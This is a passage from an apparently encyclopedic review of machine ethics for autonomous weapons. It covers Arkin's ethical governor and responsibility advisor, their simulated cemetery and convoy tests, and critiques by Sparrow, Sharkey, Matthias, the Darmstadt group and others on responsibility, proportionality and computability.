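2  Is any prohibition true?               Yes: hold fire, report, replan

(if the target has surrendered or is

wounded, tell troops to take a prisoner)
3  Is at least one obligation true?       No:  hold fire, continue mission
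4  Is there a proportionate attack?       No:  hold fire, continue mission
5  Attack
```

The "lethality permitter", a gateway between the controller and the drone's hardware, physically blocks a shot. If any check fails, the permitter receives a suppression message and the drone resumes its mission. The main loop that the group published in 2009 lacked the "no" branch of step 4, so the program went straight from optimising proportionality to firing. The separate proportionality procedure could already return a failure, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) added the missing branch to the main loop.

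Like the Rensselaer method, the governor needs a positive reason to allow a shot. Under step 3, the mission orders must call for an attack on that kind of target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argued that this requirement helps trace responsibility for a killing to the people who wrote and accepted the orders. The requirement also leaves the robot no discretion to spare a target that passes every check, so the robot must fire unless an operator stops it.

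Although the group's diagrams mention deontic logic, the prototype doesn't use any. "Prohibition" and "obligation" are labels on two lists of formulas, and a small interpreter written in the programming language Lisp works out whether each formula is true. Arkin and colleagues considered simpler logic sufficient because the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. Prohibitions win every conflict because the program tests them first. Chisholm's paradox can't arise, since the governor never derives one duty from another. For the same reason, it can't work out what a robot owes to people it has already harmed, and the only duty of that sort in the loop is the call to take a prisoner. (A separate component, the ethical adaptor, takes weapons away from the robot after unexpected harm.)

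### Choosing a weapon and a place to release it

Step 4 has its own procedure. Its limits come from a table that matches the military necessity of a target, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the collateral damage the robot may cause:

| Military necessity | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The group described these values as purely hypothetical. To use such a table, someone must rate the target and decide how many deaths count as "low". Levels 3 and 4 have the same effect. At level 5, the table permits even the highest category of damage, so only the prohibitions and the search for a less harmful release position limit the attack.

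The drone's weapons also had invented statistics. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, they were:

| Weapon | Chance of success | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500-pound guided bomb) | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The bomb's casualty radius is 100 times the missile's, so it endangers civilians over an area 10,000 times as large. The program estimates the harm from each possible attack, which the group called "carnage", by combining these radii with what the drone's sensors report about nearby people and buildings. In simplified form, the search runs as follows:

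```
Start with the most effective weapon
Repeat:
    For each release position that would neutralise the target:
        Skip the position if it breaks a prohibition
        Otherwise estimate the carnage
        Remember the position with the least carnage
    If that carnage is acceptable for this level of necessity:
        Return this weapon and position
    Otherwise change to a less effective weapon
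    If no weapon is left, return failure
```

This procedure takes one weapon at a time, starting with the most effective, and looks for the release position that minimises harm. It considers a smaller weapon only if the larger one has no acceptable position. If the bomb would kill one bystander from its best position and that is acceptable under the table, the search ends, even if a missile would have killed nobody.

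The original pseudocode also seems to contain an error. Read literally, it compares the limit with the carnage at the last position tried instead of the lowest carnage found, so it would sometimes reject a weapon that had an acceptable position. The error may exist only in the published summary, but anyone who reads the steps closely can find it.

### A cemetery and a convoy

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. A fixed-wing drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs followed a set path over two kill zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

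The cemetery scenario is based on a real event. In July 2006, a US drone photographed about 190 Taliban fighters standing in rows in southern Afghanistan. US forces considered bombing them but held fire after concluding that the men were on the grounds of a cemetery, probably at a funeral, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. NBC News reported that Army officers had wanted to attack but that the rules of engagement had prevented them.

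In the simulation, the drone identifies a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral and the controller orders an attack. The evidence generator lists four facts: the target is discriminated, within the kill zone, near a cultural landmark, and a muster (a gathering of troops). The governor tests the prohibitions and finds that the one on cultural sites applies. It suppresses the shot and reports the reason, without needing to check the obligations or look for a weapon.

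The governor's decision matches what the American forces did, but the program's task was easier. The real observers watched for a considerable time before they worked out where the men were and what they were probably doing. The simulated drone had a map showing the cemetery, and someone had already classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks. The governor's ban on attacking such sites is also firmer than American policy. Defense officials told reporters they couldn't promise to spare them in every battle, because militants often take cover there.

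In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. None of the prohibitions applies to the convoy itself, and the mission orders require the drone to attack enemy convoys, so the program next checks proportionality. The target's necessity is 2, so the table allows low collateral damage.

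The program starts with the bomb. The blast would damage the hospital from some release positions, which is prohibited, and the apartment building from others, which is too much harm for a target of this importance. The search eventually finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor accepts the attack because no release position for the bomb would avoid civilian casualties altogether.

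A Hellfire might have spared the taxi, but nothing in the published procedure would have made the program try one. The argument for the bomb is that, on the group's figures, it had a 90 percent chance of destroying the convoy, against 20 percent for one missile. If each missile's success were independent of the others, firing all four would raise the chance to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. A commander might accept that lower chance to keep the taxi's occupants alive, or might not if the convoy were carrying rockets, but the program never makes this comparison. The group wanted its design to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which attackers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths and not merely avoid intending them. A search that compared weapons as well as positions would have come closer to following this principle.

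The result also depends on how the program counts people indoors. According to the weapon table, the bomb would leave a building 1,000 feet away undamaged, but everyone in and around the building would be within the casualty radius.

The two scenarios treat protected places inconsistently. The cemetery shielded everyone near it, but the convoy next to the hospital remained a legitimate target as long as the blast missed the building. There is no obvious reason to give a cemetery more protection than a hospital, and the difference presumably comes from how the programmers wrote the two rules.

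### What an inspector could read

After the cemetery mission, an investigator could read a decision trace along these lines:

```
Proposed action   attack enemy muster
Evidence          target discriminated
                  target within kill zone
                  target near cultural landmark
                  target is a muster
Violated rule     Cultural Proximity Prohibition (laws of war)
Result            shot suppressed, commander informed
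```

The program rebuilds its evidence at every check, so someone would have to arrange to save it. An investigator could then compare each line with the map and the video, look up the legal rule behind the prohibition, and confirm that the result follows.

The trace would not show why the perception software took the men for enemy soldiers. For the convoy, it could include the weapon, the release position, the estimated harm and the necessity rating of 2, but not whether that rating was sensible. It would also not include what a Hellfire would have done, because the program didn't calculate it. An investigator could estimate that by rerunning the calculation with a Hellfire, if the inputs survive.

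Arkin's group deliberately kept the robot's ethical components readable and did not advocate neural networks, or any other learning without explicit symbols, for them. The group accepted changes to the stored rules as long as people could inspect them, the robot made none during a mission, and the operator received an explanation before the next mission. This policy didn't extend to the perception software, on which every rule depends.

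### The responsibility advisor

The governor runs only after "a person has accepted responsibility", and a separate program, the responsibility advisor, obtains that acceptance. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody could justly be held responsible for their war crimes. Arkin and colleagues replied that a system can solve this problem by making people explicitly accept responsibility at each step. They argued that if a robot's beliefs are explicit and inspectable, the people who designed, deployed and commanded it remain responsible because they controlled those beliefs. They excluded learning robots from this argument.

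Before a mission, the advisor takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, which a server verifies.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor shows each obligation to use force in plain English, along with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one by one.
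4. The advisor shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility, and the advisor sends the rules to the governor.

The advisor also handles overrides. Each one reverses the governor's current setting:

| Governor's setting | Override | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
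| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

A single operator can stop an attack immediately. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to force a shot that the governor has blocked. The operator must first read an explanation of every rule the shot would break and tick each one off. The system then reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues hoped that this would make people think carefully before using the override, and suggested that it might be wiser to leave it out, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

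Taken literally, the table is dangerous because an override used to stop an attack can later permit one. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack on a truck, and the truck then parks in a cemetery. The governor's setting changes from "fire" to "do not fire", and the override, still switched on, reverses this into permission to fire. A working system would need separate controls for stopping a shot and for forcing one. Arkin described separate controls to Communications of the ACM, comparing the one that stops a shot to a big red button.

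To test the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user planning two missions. One was the cemetery mission, and the other came from a video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents planting a bomb and then received instructions to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both cases. For the cemetery, it showed that the mission required firing on enemy targets but prohibited firing on any that were near cultural property.

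This showed that the program could retrieve and display its rules, but not that a tired officer would read them or act differently afterwards. Many people tick boxes without reading the text beside them, and a signature given that way identifies who will take the blame without showing that anyone understood the risk. The group was planning experiments to test whether the advisor led people to follow the laws of war more closely.

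### Simulation only

The governor never controlled a real weapon in these tests. The simulation supplied the targets' identities, so the tests did not measure how often real sensors would mistake a wedding for a gathering of fighters. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that the design assumed targets would be identified accurately, which the technology of the time could not do in most situations. The blast radii were invented, and the designers knew the right answer to the cemetery scenario before they ran it.

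The simulated enemy didn't try to fool the drone either. Real fighters who learned about the cultural rule could meet in cemeteries or launch rockets from beside a mosque. The governor would keep the drone from firing, even while the rockets endangered the people they were aimed at. Fighters could also try to make civilians look like a legitimate target, hoping to provoke an attack they could publicise.

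The scenarios are good evidence that the program applied its rules as written and that a person could follow how it did so. They don't test Arkin's hypothesis about soldiers, because nobody gave soldiers and robots the same decisions and compared the results. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" in the conclusions of his 2007 design report, which the security writer Bruce Schneier excerpted on his blog (Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

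No military is publicly known to have adopted the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in a project like this and get little or no feedback, though the Department of Defense was still talking to him. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he still described the governor as a prototype and thought ethical software of this kind was probably a decade or two from use in battle. By then his laboratory had adapted it for healthcare. A small humanoid robot used rules from occupational therapy manuals to step in when relations between a person with early Parkinson's disease and their caregiver began to break down.

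## Objections from law, responsibility and computability, 2007 onwards

Arkin's group built its responsibility advisor partly to answer Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. Sparrow asked who should stand trial when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. Other critics argued that the laws of war require human judgement, that a governor is the wrong kind of device for the job, or that a machine that always chooses correctly is mathematically impossible.

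### Who answers for the surrendering column

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error and no confusion about orders. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow's argument has four premises:

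1. Nobody may use a weapon in war unless someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for the choices of a fully autonomous weapon.
3. The commanding officer cannot justly answer for them either.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.

It follows that nobody may use fully autonomous weapons in war.

The first premise rests on the respect armies owe their enemies. Sparrow thought killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allowed for accidents, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause.

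The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things that its makers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander is a better candidate for blame, since an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepted the same rule for existing weapons. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a decision he or she didn't make. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and a machine that suffered as people do would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier.

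That puts the weapon in the position of a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but understands too little to deserve punishment. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the choice. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher in Hong Kong who had worked as a software developer, compared such harms to earthquakes in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012). Nobody is at fault, on this comparison, if a building meets every regulation and still collapses. Matthias thought the law could deal with damages by treating the machine as responsible and making it carry insurance, much as it treats companies, but he saw no similar solution for criminal guilt.

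Most replies dispute the third premise. A commander can deserve blame for a shot without controlling it. An officer acts recklessly by sending a drone that can't recognise a white flag to a front where troops are surrendering, whatever the drone then does. Responsibility is even easier to trace with Arkin's governor, because named people choose the mission, set the thresholds and sign for the constraints. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem.

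*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, argues that his view rests on an incoherent assumption. In the bombing case, for example, if the aircraft chose to bomb the column for its own reasons, it is hard to explain why it isn't to blame. If it didn't, the choice belongs to the people who built and sent it. Child soldiers are Sparrow's best answer, since they seem to make real choices without being fully to blame.

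These replies work when somebody was careless. If everybody was careful and the weapon still bombed the column, the officer's signature doesn't make it fair to punish them. The first premise tolerates occasional accidents, so how much this matters depends on how often it would happen. Written rules should make such cases rarer, since an investigator can often find the missing or mistaken rule and the person who wrote it. A learned controller may contain no such mistake, and Arkin's group left learning robots out of its argument.

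Sparrow agreed that human approval of every shot would avoid the dilemma for a while, though he expected fast combat and radio jamming to eventually remove people from the decision. He pointed out that even a fighter pilot who makes the decision to fire may base it only on an icon that software has generated from radar data and marked friend or foe. An officer who signs for a rule about rocket launchers is in a similar position if the perception software then mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

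In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later accepted that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged. By then he based his objection mainly on respect for the people the machines target.

### The law's demand for judgement

The legal objection is that the law of targeting requires human judgement, and a weapon that selects its own targets attacks without it. If both premises are true, using such a weapon is unlawful however well it performs. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2012) defended the first premise, arguing that the requirement is implicit in the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity. Because the requirement is only implicit, it is open to dispute, and lawyers who read the same rules as standards for results reject it.

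Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, put more weight on what machines can't do. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) listed three things that robots need for distinction but lack. Their sensors could detect a human being but little more. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since the 1977 treaty defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant. Robots also had no common sense about battlefields. For example, Israel's Harpy drone can recognise an enemy radar but can't determine whether it is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

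Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argued that a soldier must understand people's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Noto La Diega, 2018) describes a mother who runs towards her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might register one person running towards two armed people.

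Sharkey's first gap has narrowed much faster than he expected. He thought machines might achieve limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. In 2014 a critic of hype about autonomy cited a recognition system that was right 15.8 percent of the time across 20,000 kinds of object. Little more than a decade later, Russia's V2U drone was reportedly finding and attacking targets by itself. Neural networks have also made the second gap less of an obstacle, because they can learn from examples how to sort people without a written definition, but nobody can read the definition they have learned. The third gap is the hardest to assess, since a test can cover only the misleading scenes that somebody thought to include.

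Sharkey distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, and the US military already had software for this, known as bugsplat. If 200 children were in a school near the target, the software might find a bomb that killed only 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the strike would achieve and whom it would kill.

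Arkin's necessity table is a good test of this distinction. The governor's search for a release position addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, the program uses the target's necessity rating to look up how much collateral damage to allow. Suppose a rating of 2 allows only "low" damage, meaning at most two civilian deaths. A strike on a convoy rated 2 is then permissible if it would kill two civilians, but not if it would kill three. If an intelligence officer raises the rating to 3, the strike that would kill three becomes permissible, though nothing on the road has changed. The program compares the numbers correctly, but the law doesn't supply the rating or the cut-off.

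The highest rating, 5, has a worse fault. It allows "high" damage, with no upper limit. Noto La Diega asks whose values should decide whether to kill 600 civilians to hit 14 al-Qaeda leaders. If somebody had rated the leaders 5, the table would allow those deaths. Under the law, civilian harm can be excessive however valuable the target is. A programmer could add an upper limit, but someone would have to choose it. Noto La Diega gives the example of a rule to fire if fewer than ten children are near a terrorist, and doubts that anyone has the legitimacy to decide once and for all that nine is acceptable.

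The table does show that a machine needn't solve the hard problem itself. People can solve it beforehand, though crudely. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) proposes three ways of doing so, each with a fairly obvious weakness:

| Method | When people judge | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon only where there are no civilians | When choosing the area | Civilians may enter it |
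| Send it only on strikes that a commander has already found proportionate | Before launch | The scene may change before impact |
| Give each type of military hardware a "price tag" in acceptable civilian harm | Long before the battle | A broken-down tank has the same price as one about to fire |

According to the paper, these methods should be good enough for most key tasks in conventional warfare. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, also defends advance judgement, on the ground that the law requires only that a weapon's use be lawful given what is known when it is deployed. Noto La Diega objects that proportionality has no role where there are no civilians. That is true, but it also means that deployments there can't violate proportionality. His warning that an area can change is a stronger objection. Even an empty desert may turn out to contain lost and wounded soldiers, whom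 it is unlawful to attack.

Advance judgement therefore suits a short attack on warships or on tanks far from any town. It is much less suitable for a drone that circles a town for six hours, because the commander's estimates of the target's importance and the number of bystanders may be out of date by the time the drone fires.

### Is a governor the right device?

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argued that Arkin's comparison with the steam governor is dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine doesn't want it to explode and has every reason to keep the governor working, but an army wants to win, and a strict ethical governor will sometimes get in the way. A steam governor corrects an engine's speed towards a set value, whereas Matthias thought that moral behaviour has no such reference value and that conscience and dissent are central to it. He also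 accused Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and moral rules.

The conflict of interest is real but limited. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the military also worries about war-crimes charges, soldiers' morale and hostility among local people. The military therefore has reasons to want a governor that stops blatant crimes, but these are weaker reasons to want strict settings in borderline cases. The people who fill in the necessity table also have a motive to be lenient.

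Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that independent outsiders should therefore build such modules and that the public should be able to inspect the code. The enemy also has an interest in reading it, because its fighters hope to be treated morally. Even a transparent design reassures nobody outside the army if only the army may read its rules. But if the rules were published, enemy fighters could also learn from them where to hide.

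Matthias also thought that rules of engagement were too contradictory to control a robot. He cited the Kosovo rules in Arkin's book, where one rule protected civilians and civilian objects and another made enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets. Matthias took the second rule to include airliners. The governor would handle this conflict better than he suggested, because it tests prohibitions first. The rule protecting civilians would therefore take precedence, provided that the perception software recognised the airliner.

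His point about dissent is harder to answer. During the Third Reich and the Arab Spring, some soldiers saved lives by refusing to shoot. A governor can also block an order, and might do so when frightened soldiers would obey, but only on grounds the army has written into it. If a regime removes the rule against firing on demonstrators, the machine will fire even where some soldiers might refuse.

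Nyagudi Musandu, an independent researcher in Nairobi, accepted that autonomous weapons were coming but objected that the governor only holds back attacks that another program has generated (Musandu 2014). Musandu argued that it can't produce a lawful and effective attack by itself, and that too many constraints could block legitimate attacks. This isn't quite fair, since the governor does search for better weapons and release positions. But even a perfect governor couldn't make up for a bad controller. For example, if the controller doesn't include a warning to the people in a building before an attack, the governor won't add one.

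In Musandu's alternative, the weapon stays locked until the features of a target generate a digital key that fits one of several rules. Conflicting rules cancel each other, and the weapon waits for a new key. People decide on military necessity before deploying the weapon. Musandu would let unsupervised learning restrain an attack but not start one. The design still depends on sensors to determine whether the target is a combatant, which was the weakness of Arkin's design.

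Other critics thought the governor mainly made autonomous weapons look respectable. *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* calls this research an "ethical smoke-screen", and Noto La Diega calls the artificial conscience a marketing ruse. He argues, among other things, that programmers choose the values without democratic control and that law and ethics are separate. The second argument is an odd objection to Arkin's prototype, whose rules come from the laws of war and rules of engagement, but a better objection to the word "ethical".

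Sharkey illustrated this complaint about language with a care home. The owner turns the heating down to save money, residents fall ill, and a court forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical. Sharkey thought that calling a robot "humane" leads people to credit it with mercy or understanding.

None of this shows that the governor would fail to stop unlawful shots. The governor had limited success as marketing, however. According to Sharkey, a US defence advisory board cited Arkin's work and then warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners distracts from writing good rules of engagement.

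### A question no program can always answer

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler of the Technical University of Darmstadt constructed a situation with one clearly right choice, complete information and no element of chance, yet no computer can always find that choice.

They led up to it with three versions of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram. In the first, people will get hurt on either track. In the second, the only way to stop a villain from sending the tram towards some workers is to shoot her, but she is about to change her mind. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but you don't know that it has rusted solid. A person would do no better than a robot in any of these.

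In the fourth version, the villain says she has reformed and has written the software for a new automatic switch. She hands over the source code. A robot must keep her in custody if any input could ever make the software send a tram onto a track where people are working, and must otherwise release her.

The proof relies on the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose that such a program did exist, and call it Halts. Then anybody could write this:

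```
Contrary(p):
    if Halts(p, p) = yes:   loop for ever
    if Halts(p, p) = no:    stop
```

Contrary takes the text of a program *p*, uses Halts to predict whether *p* would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it loops for ever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

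The villain can hide the same question in her switch. Let B be any program and *y* any input to it:

```
Switch(z):
    n = length of z
    run B on y for n steps
    if B has stopped:   send the tram to the closed track
    otherwise:          leave the switch alone
```

Switch always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to the length of its input. But some input will kill the workers if and only if B eventually stops on *y*. A robot that judged every such switch correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The robot can try longer and longer inputs until it finds a deadly one, but if the switch is safe, the search never ends and an innocent engineer is never released from custody.

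In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some self-driving convoys. Drones land on suspicious vehicles, read the software and must use deadly force only if the software is malicious.

The theorem is sound, but it depends on inputs of unlimited length. If the switch accepts at most 1,000 symbols, the robot can find the answer in about 1,000 runs, one for each length, because only the length of the input affects what Switch does. More generally, a program with limited memory and limited inputs has a finite number of cases, and a computer could in principle check them all. In practice there may be far too many, since an input of 100 bytes has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or more than 10²⁴⁰.

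A deadline creates a similar difficulty, because a robot with an hour to decide will sometimes run out of time. Its designer must choose in advance whether it then holds the engineer or releases her. Englert and colleagues left open how often hard cases would arise, and noted that even defining a typical program is difficult.

The argument largely doesn't apply to Arkin's governor, because the governor doesn't analyse other programs. It checks a short list of formulas against a short list of facts, which always takes a limited number of steps. Its mistakes would come from wrong facts or badly chosen rules. The theorem also isn't a reason to prefer people over machines, since the Darmstadt group didn't claim that a human guard would judge the code any better.

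As a practical way around the problem, Englert and colleagues recommended that manufacturers supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof takes a finite time, even though finding one may take for ever. The engineer could go free as soon as her proof passed. In any given proof system, some safe programs have no proof, so the rule would reject a few good switches, but a buyer could ask for a different one. They also wanted weapons to keep digitally signed logs that investigators could trust.

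The group nevertheless supported a ban, partly because it feared that a government might excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error. That excuse would misuse the theorem, which proves that every general method for checking programs fails on some of them. It doesn't show that a particular drone's bombing of a bus was unavoidable.

### Soldiers as the standard

Arkin answers many of these objections by arguing that soldiers fail the same tests. According to Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009), he also saw no fundamental limitation that would prevent future robots from distinguishing combatants from noncombatants. He argues that a machine that broke the laws of war less often than the troops it replaced would spare innocent people, and that its remaining mistakes would be a poor reason to forbid it.

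The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman applied this reasoning to responsibility. In a passage that Sharkey quotes, they argued that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on having someone to prosecute could block machines that would reduce civilian harm. Sharkey replied that many more civilians could be in danger without a clear chain of accountability. Neither side offers figures to support its prediction.

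Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, is among the later defenders of autonomous weapons. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis go further than Arkin and conclude that ethical autonomous weapons should replace humans in war entirely, until someone finds a better way to fight ethically. They would allow only ethical machines to replace people, so their conclusion does not support deploying a machine that nobody has shown to act ethically.

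*Crimes of Dispassion*, a 2023 paper, objects that such defences are too abstract and idealised. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because killing becomes a routine that someone else has authorised. If so, the machines could make the surrounding army behave worse even while following their own rules. Matthias made a simpler objection to Reisener and Lehr, which was that some shoppers steal but nobody proposes to let only machines do the shopping. The comparison is weak, since massacre is a much better reason than theft to replace people. His examples of soldiers who refused to fire are more useful, because a survey of misconduct like the one Arkin relied on leaves them out.

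To settle the comparison, researchers would have to put soldiers and machines through the same encounters, with people playing the enemy and trying to fool both. The soldiers should be well trained and have the same sensors as the machines, and some should have a governor advising them. Otherwise, researchers would attribute the benefits of better equipment to autonomy. Military lawyers could then judge each decision without knowing whether a soldier or a machine made it. They would need to count missed lawful targets as well as unlawful shots, because a weapon could avoid all unlawful shots by never firing.

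Such a trial would have to be large. If soldiers fire unlawfully in one encounter out of 1,000, a machine would have to go through about 3,000 independent encounters without firing unlawfully to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is lower. Even then, the average could hide the risk that one software fault may affect every drone in a fleet on the same day, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes. Researchers would therefore also need records from real operations, including what the sensors detected, who died and which attacks the weapon or its operator called off.

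They would also have to find out whether armies with such weapons fight more often, as most respondents to Arkin's questionnaire expected. An army that halved the civilian deaths in each battle but fought three times as many battles would kill 50 percent more civilians.

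## Whether machine ethics should follow logic or human psychology, 2008–2019

Any comparison of soldiers with machines needs a standard for the right decision. For the Rensselaer group, a robot's decision was right if it followed from sound principles. Other researchers thought it should match the judgement of competent people, whether or not anyone could state the principles behind that judgement. The two standards usually give the same answer. Shelling a full school, for example, is wrong by either one. They can give different answers when a decision depends on a concept such as intention.

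Suppose a drone can destroy an ammunition store at the edge of a village, but the blast will also wreck the village's only well. Wrecking the well wouldn't help the attack, and the commander doesn't care whether it happens. The drone's orders forbid intentional damage to civilian property but allow unintended damage if it is proportionate. A logician might define an effect as intended only if it is the goal of a plan or a step towards that goal. Wrecking the well is neither, so the drone can go on to the proportionality check.

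Most people don't seem to use the word "intentionally" in this way. Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist* reviews experiments in which moral judgements influenced what people believed about intentions and causes. In the best-known one, a company chairman approves a profitable scheme after hearing that it will harm the environment, which he says he doesn't care about. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the scheme will help the environment and he is just as indifferent, most say he did not help it intentionally. On this pattern, many people would say that the commander wrecked the well intentionally, and a drone that used their concept of intention would have to hold fire.

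A logician can reply that people are letting disapproval distort a question of fact, and that nobody builds a calculator to copy human mistakes in arithmetic. But ethics lacks the agreed standard of correctness that arithmetic has. Philosophers test moral principles against intuitions about particular cases and revise whichever seems weaker. People also wrote the drone's orders, and if its definition of "intentional" differs from theirs, it will follow a rule they never meant to give.

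The psychological standard is also incomplete, because someone must decide who counts as competent. A robot that copied all of soldiers' opinions would accept some acts that the law forbids, such as torture, which some American troops tolerated in the 2006 survey.

### Logicians turn to psychology

Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, who had both worked on the hospital robots, asked their field to respect the evidence on how people make moral judgements. Their *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013) argues that a machine that judges people, whatever its ethical code, needs some account of free will, of what a person is and of who can bear responsibility. Philosophers have not agreed on these matters, so programmers have no settled definitions to encode. Bello and Bringsjord saw no hope of building a machine that would always act rightly according to some general ethic and could also explain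 itself to the people working with it.

They proposed studying the concepts ordinary people use and building computer models of the mental processes behind them. Their test case was intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They started with an existing model of mindreading, the ability to work out what others believe and want. They then added psychological distance, the theory that people think about remote things more abstractly than near ones. They suggested that these two factors might explain much of the variation in people's answers, and described the results as initial.

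Even if a model like this fit the data perfectly, it would not settle the moral question. If people judged a killing less harshly because it was far away, an accurate model would reproduce that pattern, and a designer would have to decide whether to keep it in a drone. Most designers would presumably remove it, which means correcting human judgement by some further principle.

A model of moral intuition is harder to inspect than a rule. A lawyer can compare a rule about hospitals with the treaty it comes from. The model's verdict comes from several interacting parts, each included because it fits some experiment. An inspector would have to check whether the program matches people's judgments and then whether those judgments are right. However, an officer working beside the robot may find an explanation such as "he did it on purpose" easier to follow than a proof.

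A less controversial use of psychology is to help robots get the facts right. Even a strict logicist could accept a psychological model for that purpose. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that robots need some understanding of other people's minds for their ethical reasoning to start from correct inputs. A robot can't apply a rule about surrender unless it can tell that a man walking forward with his hands raised wants to give himself up.

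Logic can also serve as a theory of psychology. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, used the formal logic of obligation to model a famous reasoning puzzle. People see four cards and must choose which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Fewer than 25 percent choose correctly, but 75 percent do when the rule is that nobody under 21 may drink beer and the cards show ages and drinks.

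Here is a military version. A vehicle that carries rockets ought not to display a red cross. A checkpoint guard who sees a truck with a red cross knows at once to look inside for rockets. The obvious formula misses this:

```
Rule as written       rockets → OB ¬cross
Guard sees            cross
Conclusion needed     OB ¬rockets
```

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the written rule only creates a duty once somebody has found rockets. Furbach and Schon had to add a second norm in the other direction (here, cross → OB ¬rockets) before they could derive the answer that people give. A faithful translation of an English rule can therefore leave out an inference that most readers would make without noticing.

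People may not have a single faculty for reasoning about duties. Furbach and Schon cite a patient with brain damage, R.M., who scored about as well as other people on rules about taking precautions (70 percent) but 31 points lower on rules about social exchange. They took this as evidence that no single deontic logic can describe all human reasoning about duties.

### Rules, learning and ethicists' verdicts

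The US Navy's Office of Naval Research had earlier commissioned a survey of the options, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). It called the logicist route "top-down" because it starts from a theory and turns it into software. In the "bottom-up" route, a robot learns from experience, as children do, by trying things and receiving praise or correction.

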